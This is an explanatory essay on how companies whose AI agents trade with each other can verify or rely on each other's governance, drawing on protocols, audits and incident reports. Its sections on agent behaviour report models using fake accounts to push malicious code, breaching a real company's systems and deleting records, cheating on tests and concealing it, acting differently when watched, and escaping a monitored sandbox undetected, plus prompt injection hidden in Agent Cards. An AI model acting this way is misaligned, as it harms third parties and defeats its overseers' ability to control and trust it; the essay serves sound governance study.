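# How AI agents from different operators could rely on each other's governance regimes

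## What does it mean to rely on another operator's rules for its AI agents?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and takes actions with software tools to carry out a task. Its operator is the organisation that deploys it and answers for what it does. Operators put constraints on their agents, such as a spending cap or a ban on passing data on. When agents of two operators do business, each operator has a stake in the other's constraints, which it did not write and cannot switch on or off. It can check for itself that its counterparty (the other operator or that operator's agent) keeps to them, or it can accept the other operator's enforcement in place of its own check. Reliance here means the second option.

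Trade regulators have faced the same choice for decades. Whenever a country imports a machine, its officials must either test it again or accept a test done abroad, and much of the regulators' experience with both approaches has been bad. Operators of AI agents have very little experience with this choice so far, because their agents rarely interacted until recently.

An operator controls more than the language model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a loop. The model plans a step, the surrounding software turns the plan into an action, the result comes back to the model, and the loop starts again. The operator can therefore put a constraint in the model's written instructions, which the model may misread, or in the software, which can block an action outright. An outsider who exchanges messages with the agent sees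 neither. These constraints are part of the operator's governance regime, which consists of the rules its agents are under and the people, software, audits and laws that enforce them.

Agents of different companies have begun to settle real orders with each other. *The Two-Sided Agentic Market in Enterprise Procurement* (Holland, 2026) gives figures from Keelvar, the purchasing platform that Holland founded. Suppliers' agents first bid to buyers' agents there in December 2025, in 74 purchasing events. In July 2026 they did so in 1,420 events, about 8% of all events on the platform that month. Most of these are simple purchases, such as freight and packaging reorders, where the supplier encodes a price formula once and its agent applies it to each request. Such bidding software may be much less flexible than the agents that Reid and colleagues have in mind, and Holland has a product to sell.

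### A manufacturer and a supplier

Suppose a Dutch manufacturer buys machined parts from a supplier in California. The manufacturer's AI purchasing agent sends drawings and asks for prices, and the supplier's AI sales agent quotes, negotiates and accepts orders. The two companies have agreed that the supplier's agent must not pass the drawings on to anyone else, must get approval from a human at the supplier for any order above €50,000, and must keep logs of what it does.

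The manufacturer can check the order limit without taking the supplier's word for it, because it is a party to every order and sees every amount. Its own software can hold any order above €50,000 until an approval arrives with the digital signature of a named person at the supplier. The software can also add up orders that come in quick succession, in case the agents have split a large order into several small ones. *When Your Agent Negotiates Against Someone Else’s* (2026), from the software industry association MACH Alliance, describes a prototype with a similar check on the buyer's side, where the payment software holds any payment above $9,100 until a person approves it. A signature shows that somebody used the approver's key, not that a person read the order, but the manufacturer can still make sure that no order above the limit goes through unsigned.

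The logs sit on the supplier's servers. A contract can give the manufacturer a right to inspect them, but the inspection comes after the events, perhaps months later. The manufacturer can compare its own copy of every message between the two agents with the supplier's. In the MACH Alliance prototype, each company keeps a signed record of its own half of the negotiation, chained so that later edits are obvious, and the two halves together prove what the agents agreed. This comparison covers only the messages between the two agents. If the supplier's agent sent a file to a subcontractor, only the supplier could have recorded it, and the manufacturer can't tell a missing entry from an event that never happened. Reid and colleagues point out that a signed record commits a participant to its accuracy but does not prove that the action happened. An audit can therefore expose bad record-keeping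 and support a claim for damages, but it comes too late to prevent the actions it examines.

The manufacturer can check almost nothing about whether the supplier keeps its drawings confidential. The supplier needs the drawings to make the parts, and once it has them, any leak would happen inside its own systems and may leave no trace the manufacturer could find. The manufacturer also cannot call the drawings back. Reid and colleagues call this risk of dealing across company lines "cross-boundary irreversibility": once data has moved to another organisation, the sender cannot undo the transfer alone. It has to rely on cooperation, contract disputes or courts, all of which are slow compared with software.

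Even an operator with full access to its own agent finds it hard to stop the agent from revealing secrets. The buying agent in the MACH Alliance prototype had to purchase 100 tents without revealing its ceiling of $94 each, while explaining its offers in ordinary prose. Because a language model can write a sum of money in many ways, its builders wrote a test that compares the numbers in outgoing messages with the private figures. They caught one figure written as "9.168k", and once in full-width digits, which a plain text search would miss. They could run that test because the agent was theirs, but the Dutch manufacturer cannot run it on the supplier's agent. The manufacturer can send fewer drawings, or less detailed ones, but it relies on the supplier to keep whatever it does send secret.

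The supplier has the same problem with the manufacturer. The supplier's agent may reveal a discount offered only to this customer, and the supplier must rely on the manufacturer to keep the purchasing agent from quoting that discount to a rival.

### Identity, permission and enforcement

People who work on agents often discuss this as a matter of trust or identity, which conflates three things the manufacturer might want to establish. The first is whether the software it is dealing with belongs to the Californian supplier. The second is what the agent has permission to do, such as accept orders in the supplier's name. The third is whether the supplier holds the agent to those limits.

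A credential is a digitally signed statement about an agent or operator that others can verify, and it can cover identity and permission. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends non-transferable credentials with a stated scope and time limit, with the aim of establishing which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. In the MACH Alliance prototype, the buying agent's software checks each supplier before the agent opens a negotiation. It confirms that the supplier's identifier leads to a real cryptographic key, that an issuer the buyer trusts has signed the supplier's credentials, and that one of those credentials allows the supplier's agent to commit its employer. Of the four suppliers in the directory, the one with the best prices failed, so the buying agent never sent it a message.

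A supplier that passes has not yet shown that it enforces its rules. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards and gaps in the field, gives a technical reason. The same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so proof of an agent's identity does not establish how it will behave. Reid and colleagues illustrate a more ordinary reason. A company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000. Partway through a negotiation of several days, a manager notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. The agent checked its authority only once, at the start, and closes the deal above the new limit. The agent's identity was genuine, and its permission was valid when it checked. The failure lay in how the operator connected its rule to its agent, which the seller could not see.

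This is why the manufacturer can verify every credential that the supplier's agent presents and still have to rely on the supplier to keep the drawings secret. The manufacturer would know from the credentials whom to sue over a leak, but it is less certain that a lawsuit would succeed. According to *AI Identity*, no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents as of April 2026, and the European Union's AI Act sorts systems by risk without assigning responsibility when an agent acts outside its mandate. A well-drafted contract can still make the supplier answerable, although compensation would not make a leaked drawing secret again. In Grannis's *Your agents are leaving the building* (2026), John Abel of Google Cloud recommends treating another company's agent like any other contracted service.

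### Three tiers of common governance

How much of this an operator must accept without checking depends on what it shares with the other operator. In an August 2026 Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that binds any two interacting agents.

| Tier | Who governs | Basis of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation deploys and governs every agent | Provenance: the organisation knows each agent directly |
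| Federated governance | Several organisations govern their own agents under a shared framework | Mediation: the framework and its agreement bind the participants |
| Open environments | No common authority; some participants may adopt shared standards voluntarily | Verification, or no trust at all |

The question of reliance hardly comes up under singular governance. If the manufacturer ran both the purchasing agent and the sales agent, it could read and change each one's configuration and switch either off.

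Most trade between known companies would fall under federated governance. The shared framework includes an agreement on matters such as obligations, liability and disputes. It also includes the infrastructure through which the agents interact, which may have common message formats and a common identity system. The participants can write the framework themselves, or a single party such as a marketplace can set it. The bidding on Keelvar looks like the marketplace kind, because buyers' and suppliers' agents meet on one company's platform. Reid and colleagues also place a purchasing agent and a supplier's agent under a standing agreement in this tier, among the cases where the participants' interests diverge. In August 2026 they still described the supplier's side of such negotiations as human, though Holland's figures suggest that this was already going out of date.

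In an open environment, the manufacturer's agent might find the supplier in a public directory, with no contract or shared platform connecting them. Reid and colleagues advise operators in this situation to assume that any counterparty may be hostile, even if it seems cooperative at first, since a hostile agent can easily manufacture a record of good behaviour. An operator can then limit its own agent's powers so that no counterparty could do much harm through it. Or it can deal only with agents whose operators have adopted the same voluntary standards, but the public registries and similar services it would use to verify this are still immature.

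A company chooses its tier by where it deploys its agents, so the Dutch manufacturer could move from an open environment to a federated one by signing a contract before any drawings change hands. The contract would change less than the word "federated" suggests, because each participant still governs its own agents. A confidentiality clause would oblige the supplier to protect the drawings and give the manufacturer a claim if it failed to, but only the supplier's staff and software would enforce the clause inside its systems. Shared frameworks can add controls such as joint tests and common logs, but the manufacturer would still see little more of what happens to its drawings inside those systems than it did before.

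### Impose, agree or recognise

The tiers describe what two operators have in common, but not what an operator should do about rules that differ from its own. Financial regulators worked out the options for this long before AI agents were a concern. In their terms, a firm, product or agent comes from a home jurisdiction and acts in a host jurisdiction. IOSCO (2015), the international body of securities regulators, surveyed its members and sorted the tools a host uses into three types.

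A host can impose its own rules on everyone, which IOSCO calls national treatment. Foreign firms then face the same requirements as domestic ones, regardless of how good the regulation is at home. Hong Kong, for example, requires anyone who actively markets a regulated securities service to its public to hold a local licence, even if they do so from outside the territory. A host can also agree common rules with other jurisdictions, so that a firm with permission from one can operate in the others. Regulators call this passporting. Finally, a host can recognise another jurisdiction's rules, accepting them despite their differences after judging, in the words of a later IOSCO summary, that the foreign regime is "equivalent to its own". Recognition between states takes several forms, some of which cover only product tests.

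Jurisdictions that share common rules still have to rely on each other to apply them. IOSCO found that passporting, which is based on common rules, requires a significant amount of reliance on other jurisdictions, while under national treatment a host typically gives the foreign regime no formal consideration. Under a passport, the home authority decides whether a firm meets the common rules, and the host accepts that decision.

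The manufacturer has the same options. It could impose its own rules by making the supplier's agent work inside a locked environment on the manufacturer's servers, where drawings can be viewed but not copied. That would restrict the agent but not the workshop, which needs the drawings to cut metal, and a supplier with two hundred customers could hardly work inside two hundred such environments. The two companies could instead join an industry scheme with one definition of confidential data and one log format, if such a scheme exists and their competitors can agree on it. Or the manufacturer could read the supplier's existing rules and accept them as good enough, even though they differ in detail from its own.

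The manufacturer can use different tools for different issues, and IOSCO notes that real arrangements mix them. The United States, for example, requires foreign companies to register public offerings of securities but lets many of them file accounts under international standards instead of American ones. The manufacturer could likewise impose the €50,000 limit, since it can check compliance itself. It could agree a common format for the logs with the supplier, and recognise the supplier's own rules on confidentiality, where it can't check compliance. Companies can agree all of this by contract, but only governments can decide whether a Dutch authority would accept an audit from California as proof that the manufacturer had met its own legal duty.

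With recognition, the supplier doesn't have to follow a second set of rules, but the manufacturer has to do work that the other options partly avoid. The manufacturer must find out what the supplier's confidentiality rule covers, including, for example, whether sending a drawing to the language model provider's servers counts as passing it on.

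## What must an operator know about the other side's constraints?

A supplier's promise that its sales agent does not pass on customers' drawings sounds like a single statement. For the Dutch manufacturer to rely on it, six claims have to be true:

1. The agent that receives the drawings acts for the supplier it names.
2. "Passing on" means the same thing to the supplier as it does to the manufacturer.
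3. The ban is in force in the version of the agent that is running now.
4. The ban governs what the agent does, and is more than a line in its instructions.
5. The ban will stay in force for as long as the supplier has the drawings.
6. If the agent breaks the ban, somebody will notice, tell the manufacturer and remedy the damage as far as possible.

The claims can fail separately. For example, a supplier may enforce its ban in good faith for a year, then accidentally stop enforcing it when the IT department switches to a cheaper model.

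Signed credentials can verify most of the claim about identity. This matters because agents can invent identities. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code during a British government test of hacking skills. A fake account could not present a credential with the supplier's signature.

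It is harder to establish that the ban is in force right now. Attestation, which is signed evidence of what software is running, can establish part of this. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that special hardware or cryptography can prove that a particular program produced a particular output. That does not prove that the program does what people intended. The manufacturer also needs to know which model the supplier's agent uses, its written instructions, the tools it can use and any software that blocks outgoing files. Knowing the model alone is not enough, because the same model can behave differently in different settings. Anthropic, for example, switches off its hacking safeguards for some tests and leaves them on in its released products.

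The supplier can change any of these overnight. A corrected rule may also fail to reach the agent, as with the outdated spending limit that Reid and colleagues describe. The manufacturer therefore needs notice before changes take effect. It also needs the ban to outlast the deal, since the supplier may keep the files for years.

### Two meanings of "authorised"

The two companies agreed that a human at the supplier must authorise any order above €50,000. The manufacturer takes this to mean that a named person has looked at the order and approved it. The supplier's IT staff consider an action authorised if the agent's account has permission to perform it. An order for €80,000 goes through, and the supplier's log marks it as authorised even though nobody has read the order. Nobody has lied, and an auditor who checked the supplier against its own rule would find that it had complied.

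The closest documented case involves a company and its own model. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models' task was to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve secret data. According to the prompts, they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment and left the connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It correctly identified the company as real in its written reasoning, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because the names matched and it could reach the company from the exercise network. It then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

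None of the exercise's prompts stated which systems were in scope, apparently because the people who wrote it thought the limit too obvious to write down. When Anthropic replayed parts of the runs with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so the limit had some effect once the model had a reason to apply it. Two companies have more opportunities to leave such a limit unstated, because neither knows the other's unwritten habits.

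The companies could write down a dozen awkward cases, classify them separately and compare answers, which would help more than a longer definition. Does an approval for €48,000 still count if a change of material raises the price to €53,000? Do two orders of €30,000 placed an hour apart need approval, and can a manager approve a whole quarter's orders in advance? For the drawings, they could ask about a backup service, the subcontractor who hardens the metal, and a drawing with the customer's name removed. This would take an afternoon and bring out any disagreement before it cost anybody money.

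### When relying is cheaper than checking

Once the two companies agree on what the rule means, the manufacturer can ask whether its own check is worth the cost. Let L be the loss from a breach, c the cost of checking one order, p the chance of a breach if the manufacturer doesn't check, and p′ the chance if it does. The second chance is not zero, because no check catches everything. Relying on the supplier costs pL per order on average, and checking costs c + p′L. The manufacturer should rely only if

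(p − p′)L < c, or equivalently p < p′ + c/L.

Suppose the supplier cancels any large order that it later finds its managers never approved, and each cancellation costs the manufacturer €50,000 in lost production. Phoning the supplier to confirm an order takes an employee a few minutes and costs €4. Even with the call, one large order in 10,000 is cancelled. The threshold is then 0.0001 + 4/50,000, or 0.00018. The manufacturer should stop phoning only if fewer than one large order in about 5,600 would be cancelled without the call.

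The threshold is low because the check is cheap. If confirming an order took a €400 inspection, the manufacturer could accept a breach rate of up to 0.0081, or about one order in 120. Operators should therefore keep their cheap checks and consider relying on the other side where checks are expensive. The formula also assumes that €50,000 losses average out over many orders, so a small firm that one such loss could bankrupt would want a lower breach rate.

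The manufacturer has no check that would catch a leak of the drawings inside the supplier's systems, so p equals p′ and reliance comes out ahead in the formula however high the breach rate is. This result means only that a useless check is not worth running. To decide whether to send the drawings at all, the manufacturer has to compare pL with what it stands to gain from the deal.

### 16,700 clean orders

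The manufacturer could try to establish the breach rate by counting breaches. If every order has the same independent chance p of a breach, the chance that n orders in a row are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, the manufacturer needs a clean run long enough that it would have at most a 5% chance of happening if the rate were p. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n ≈ 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. For a rate of 0.00018, the manufacturer needs about 16,700 orders without a breach.

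A single breach raises the requirement to about 26,400 orders. Even a supplier with a true breach rate of 0.0001, well below the threshold, has only about a 19% chance of completing 16,700 orders without a breach.

Few companies place that many large orders. At the rate suppliers' agents were bidding on Keelvar in July 2026, the whole platform would need almost a year to reach 16,700. Software can generate thousands of simulated orders overnight, but they count only if they represent the real ones. Repeating one easy order 16,700 times would show very little about a difficult one.

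The result also applies only to the version that went through the trials. In a simulated replica of one of its incidents, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and its successor, Claude Mythos 5.1, about 30%. That update was an improvement, but trials of the old version could not have shown whether the new one would be better or worse. The supplier could reasonably object that correcting a typing error in the agent's instructions should not reset the count, but the manufacturer can't judge from outside which changes are that small.

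### Do agents keep to their constraints?

Tests of agents give little reason to assume that an agent will follow a written rule. The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

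| Model | Share of runs with cheating, average of 25 scenarios |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The worst model in the table cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best, so the supplier's choice of model matters a great deal. The cheating rates of the two Gemini 4 models, which the tracker lists six days apart, differ by more than a factor of two. A supplier that switched from one to the other to save money could change its agent's behaviour considerably without changing its rules.

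Explicitly banning cheating reduces it but does not reliably prevent it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited each of the 1,518 runs. With no instruction about cheating, models cheated in 33.0% of runs. When the prompt listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5%. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating under that prompt, and in four models the prompt increased cheating. The prompt also led models to search the web less for published solutions and probe the test's own infrastructure more.

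Anthropic's assessment suggests that a rule can also become less effective during a single task. Its researchers replayed the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to a public software repository, and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing in the model's context, the model stopped in 90% of replays. When one step of the model's own activity followed the reminder, it stopped in 55%, and when three steps did, it stopped in 40%. Without a reminder it never stopped. These replays started close to the point where the model had taken harmful actions, so they were a harsher test than a parts order. Still, a supplier that states the ban only once, at the start of a negotiation of several days, is taking a risk. It would do better to repeat the ban before every outgoing message, or to have software block drawings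 from leaving at all.

Testing an agent alone can also mislead. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate do it. Of those that saw a cheat that had passed, 94% went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the others. These agents were teammates with a shared record of work, and agents on opposite sides of a sale may influence each other less. But a supplier tests its sales agent under the wrong conditions if it tests the agent alone and then runs it alongside dozens of others that can read one another's work.

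### Agents that recognise a test

The manufacturer's trials are also less useful if the agent can tell them from real orders. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and adapt their responses, for instance by behaving more safely. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to judge whether Claude Mythos 5.2 was treating an audit as a test and letting that shape a real choice. It found this in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) discusses these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how far this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

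There is some evidence for each direction. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment that removed the passages in a model's reasoning where it recognised a test. Covert behaviour then increased, which suggests that the model had been behaving better because it thought it was being tested. In Anthropic's incidents, by contrast, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, and those copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged this for only about 1% of its actions. An agent that mistook a real order for an exercise might be more careless than its trials suggested.

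Experts have not settled how much this affects the newest models. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found in December 2026 that models sometimes act differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them. In October, Anthropic and AISI had disagreed about why newer models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5 in follow-up tests, XenoSpectrum reported. Better training could explain the improvement, or the models could have recognised the tests. A buyer of machined parts cannot tell which explanation is right. It can avoid part of the problem by using real orders as its trials and checking a random sample of them, because the agent then has no separate test to recognise.

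### From test rates to orders

Gray Swan's best result, 0.8%, doesn't show that every agent would miss the manufacturer's threshold of 0.018%, because the two numbers measure different things. Test designers pick situations in which cheating is possible and attractive, since otherwise they would learn little. Most orders for machined parts probably don't create such situations. The breach rate per order is roughly the share of orders that do, multiplied by the rate at which the agent cheats in them.

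An agent that gives in to 0.8% of temptations stays below the threshold if fewer than one order in 44 contains one. For an agent that gives in to 62.8% of them, the limit is about one order in 3,500. The manufacturer does not know how often its orders tempt the supplier's agent, and a dishonest third party could create temptations on purpose.

The rate of harmful or out-of-scope actions can vary widely with the setting. In the replica of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 did severe harm about 80% of the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the same model took actions outside the intended scope in nine of 43 runs (21%) of AISI's own hacking test, which deliberately allowed internet access. When Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet, it found three incidents involving six runs,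 or about 0.004%. That last figure covers several models and many exercises that gave them no reason to leave the test environment. All three rates come from hacking exercises, so the manufacturer can learn little from them about purchasing.

Reports from ordinary use don't establish how often agents misbehave. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users posted online, 73 of which involved unauthorised communication. Nobody has verified the reports, and calculating a rate would require the number of tasks that agents completed in the same period. Provocation tests can at least compare models under the same conditions, so the manufacturer could reasonably refuse to deal with an agent built on one of the worst performers.

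### Breaches that nobody notices

The count of clean orders assumes that the manufacturer finds out about every breach. If it finds out about only half, it needs 33,300 apparently clean orders instead of 16,700. It relies on the supplier to notice a leak of the drawings, and even developers with full access to their own models can be slow to notice incidents. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, but the company discovered it only in August, after its first search had missed the relevant transcripts. When it widened the search, it had to scan about 481 million transcripts.

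The supplier can't rely on its agent's own account of its behaviour. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. The supplier can instead use a second AI system to monitor the agent. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the kind of behaviour seen in its incidents. A different monitor, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the target was simulated.

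Monitoring may also be getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports AISI's finding that many of the properties that let monitors catch a model are weakening. In one of AISI's tests, researchers told models to break out of a simulated closed environment while a monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. When it did try, in the weakest environment, it escaped without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, as 凤凰网科技 reported, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Its undetected escapes came to about 16% of all runs. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

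Compensation also changes the calculation. If the supplier agrees to repay €40,000 of each €50,000 loss, the manufacturer's own loss falls to €10,000. The threshold rises to 0.0005, so 6,000 clean orders would be enough. But the supplier would have to be able to pay, and the manufacturer would have to learn of the breach before the deadline to claim.

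## How much can software prove when two agents meet?

Trial orders take months and reveal little about the next version of an agent. The Dutch manufacturer would rather receive evidence with the supplier's first message, in a form that its software can check in a fraction of a second. Several groups have designed systems that can establish quite reliably who sent a message and, less reliably, what software the sender was running. None can prove that the supplier will keep the drawings to itself.

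### Agent Cards

Two agents that have never met usually start from a description that one of them publishes. Google started the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, a common message format for agents, in which this description is called an Agent Card. The card is a short file at a standard web address that lists the agent's name and skills, where to send requests, and how callers should log in. The protocol's first stable version, 1.0, came out in March 2026, according to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026). *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), by the Linux Foundation, which hosts the protocol, reports more than 150 supporting organisations and production use in supply chains, finance and insurance.

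The supplier writes its own card. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines each skill on the card by a name, a description, some tags and a few example requests. If the supplier adds a promise that its agent never passes on drawings, the protocol does not check it.

The card may not come from the supplier. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, describes two known attacks. In one, an attacker copies a trusted company's card and changes only the web address, so that requests go to the attacker. In the other, an attacker hides instructions in the card's descriptions, which the model reading the card may follow. A digital signature helps against the copied card, because any change to the content invalidates the signature. But AG2's *Card Signing*, the manual of a toolkit for building agents, explains that signing a card and checking the signature are both optional.

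According to Ghumare, a valid signature on a card shows that nobody altered it, but the reader must still decide whether to do business with the organisation behind the key. The Linux Foundation is less careful when it advertises signed cards as "cryptographic identity verification", because a fraudster can also sign a card.

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the self-written skill list with credentials from whoever provided each skill or tool. The manufacturer could then verify that a known software maker issued the quoting tool to that particular sales agent. This would make it harder for an agent to advertise abilities it lacks, but the credentials would not show what the supplier does with a drawing afterwards.

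### One request, step by step

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes a fuller set of checks. Suppose the supplier's sales agent asks the manufacturer's archive agent for a drawing. Each company runs a certificate authority, which is software that issues certificates to its own agents. Before the first request, the companies exchange the public keys needed to verify each other's certificates, and they share nothing else. The manufacturer has to establish by other means, such as a meeting or a signed contract, that the key it received belongs to the supplier.

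The sales agent signs its request with its private key and attaches its certificate. At the manufacturer, a checkpoint made of ordinary code examines the request before it reaches any language model. The checkpoint verifies that the signature matches the agent's key, that the supplier's authority issued the certificate, that this authority is vouching only for its own company, and that the certificate has not expired. It also checks that the manufacturer has not revoked the supplier.

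Of the six claims behind the supplier's promise, these checks support the one about identity, that the agent acts for the company it names. They are unreliable if somebody has stolen the agent's private key, and ATI can't detect such a theft on its own. The revocation check also helps a little with the claim that the ban will last. If the manufacturer learns of a problem, it can refuse further requests, but it cannot recover files it has already sent.

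Attestation comes next, and in Nguyen and Husain's walk-through the receiving company uses it to check its own agent. The manufacturer would therefore confirm that its archive agent runs the approved model, tools and instructions. This check protects the manufacturer against tampering in its own systems but provides no evidence about the supplier's agent.

Nguyen and Husain's software package also lets the receiver check the caller. The supplier's authority writes the approved model, the tool list and a hash of the instructions into the agent's identity token. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text that changes whenever the text changes. Each request carries a signed report of what the agent is running at that moment, and the manufacturer compares it with the token.

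This is weak evidence that the ban is in force in the current version. The supplier's server produces the report, so anyone who controls the server can falsify it. The supplier also decides what to approve. If it approves instructions that omit the ban, the report and the token still match. The manufacturer would at least see that the fingerprint had changed since the previous token, and could ask why.

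The checkpoint then decides whether policy allows each database action. Under ATI's rules, an agent from another organisation may read records but never change them. Finally, the manufacturer's log records each allowed action in a signed entry, chained to the previous one so that later edits show. Somebody could still delete entries from the end of the log without breaking the chain.

The policy decision and the log would support the claims that constraints on the manufacturer's archive are enforced and that a breach would be noticed. Neither step operates inside the supplier's systems, where the ban on passing on drawings applies. No step supports the claim that both companies mean the same thing by "passing on".

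ATI avoids much of the reliance problem by having each data owner enforce its own rules. Nguyen and Husain write that neither organisation "has to trust the other's framework or model". That is true of what the sales agent can do in the archive, but not of what happens to the drawing after the policy step releases it. A similar checkpoint could enforce the €50,000 order limit.

Nguyen and Husain tested the design in a simulated group of eight organisations, although the attacks involved only two. They ran 14 kinds of attack, normally 75 times each (five language models, five wordings and three repetitions). The share of attacks stopped rose from 43% with no checks to 84% with all of them. That average depends on which attacks they included, so the results for each attack are more informative.

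In tests, attestation raised the share of attacks stopped from 0% to 100% when an agent's model was secretly replaced, and from 27% to 100% when its instructions were tampered with. The replacement model did the job, so nothing in its output revealed the swap. A supplier that quietly moves to a cheaper model makes the same kind of swap, and a configuration check catches it as long as the configuration is reported honestly.

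The agents used older, mostly small models such as GPT-4o-mini, and the simulation ran in a single process on one computer. Newer models might resist more of the attacks unaided. The comparisons of keys and fingerprints don't depend on the model, so those results should carry over better. The tests did not include a supplier that lies about its own configuration, which is the case the manufacturer has most reason to worry about.

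### Evidence about the supplier's own rules

Other designs try to pass information about one company's governance to the other. Microsoft's *ADR 0008* (2026), a design proposal for the company's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, would let an agent attach signed policy claims to a request. The claims list the purposes for which the agent may act, the countries where its data may be processed, the highest trust level at which it may operate, and an expiry time. The sales agent's claims might include "preparing quotations" and "United States". The manufacturer's software would permit the request only if both the claims and its own policy allowed it.

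A signature makes it hard for the supplier to deny later that it made the statement, which would help in a lawsuit. But the statement describes the supplier's rules without giving any evidence that its software enforces them. A supplier whose ban stopped working last month could still send the same statement.

Microsoft also proposes that each company's record of a request include a hash of the other's record, and that companies have the option of publishing hashes in a public log. A published hash would reveal a later deletion, even at the end of a company's own log, where ATI would miss it. But if the sales agent sent a drawing to a subcontractor outside the system, there would be no entry to hash.

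The manufacturer also needs a rule for deciding which of these statements to accept. King, Ramdhany and Liu (2026) propose a default in *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many internet standards. An organisation does not accept another's credentials or policy statements until the two have explicitly established trust. The draft also requires credentials to expire and recommends lifetimes of hours or days.

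*Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* (McCann, 2026) proposes both stronger evidence and a specific acceptance test. Its design prevents the code that plans the agent's steps from opening files or network connections, so nobody has to trust a promise that it won't. McCann compiles this code into WebAssembly, a format in which a program can call only the functions that its host provides. The host provides functions for reading input and writing output, but none for opening files or network connections. The planning code can only return a request, such as "send this message to this address". A separate component checks the request against the operator's rules and then carries it out.

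A certifier lists every outside function that the compiled code can call, confirms that each is on a whitelist of harmless functions, and signs a certificate of the result. The computer that runs the code then signs the certificate together with a description of the environment.

McCann gives Rice's theorem as the reason to restrict the code rather than just have an inspector read it. This result in computer science implies that no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever send data out. An inspector who recognises known tricks may still miss new ones invented by a hostile programmer. If the program has no function for sending data, the inspector doesn't need to predict whether it will send any.

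A company accepts another's evidence only if it passes four checks:

- The whitelist is one that the company recognises.
- The runtime, the software that executed the code, is one that it trusts.
- It accepts the certifier that signed the certificate.
- The whitelist version is at least as recent as the company's minimum.

Each company sets its own lists, and software can apply the test automatically. This evidence helps assess whether the ban governs what the agent does. If the planning code can act only through the component that checks requests, and that component blocks drawings addressed to third parties, the agent can't get around the ban by finding an unexpected tool.

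However, the four checks do not cover the ban itself. The whitelist contains harmless functions, and the supplier's rules about customers' data belong to the other component, which is not tested, so a sales agent could pass all four checks even if the supplier had no confidentiality rule. McCann also states that the design does not guarantee confidentiality, because the planning code could hide sensitive data inside a permitted request, for example in a web address. It is also an open question whether two companies govern the whole exchange if each fully governs its own side.

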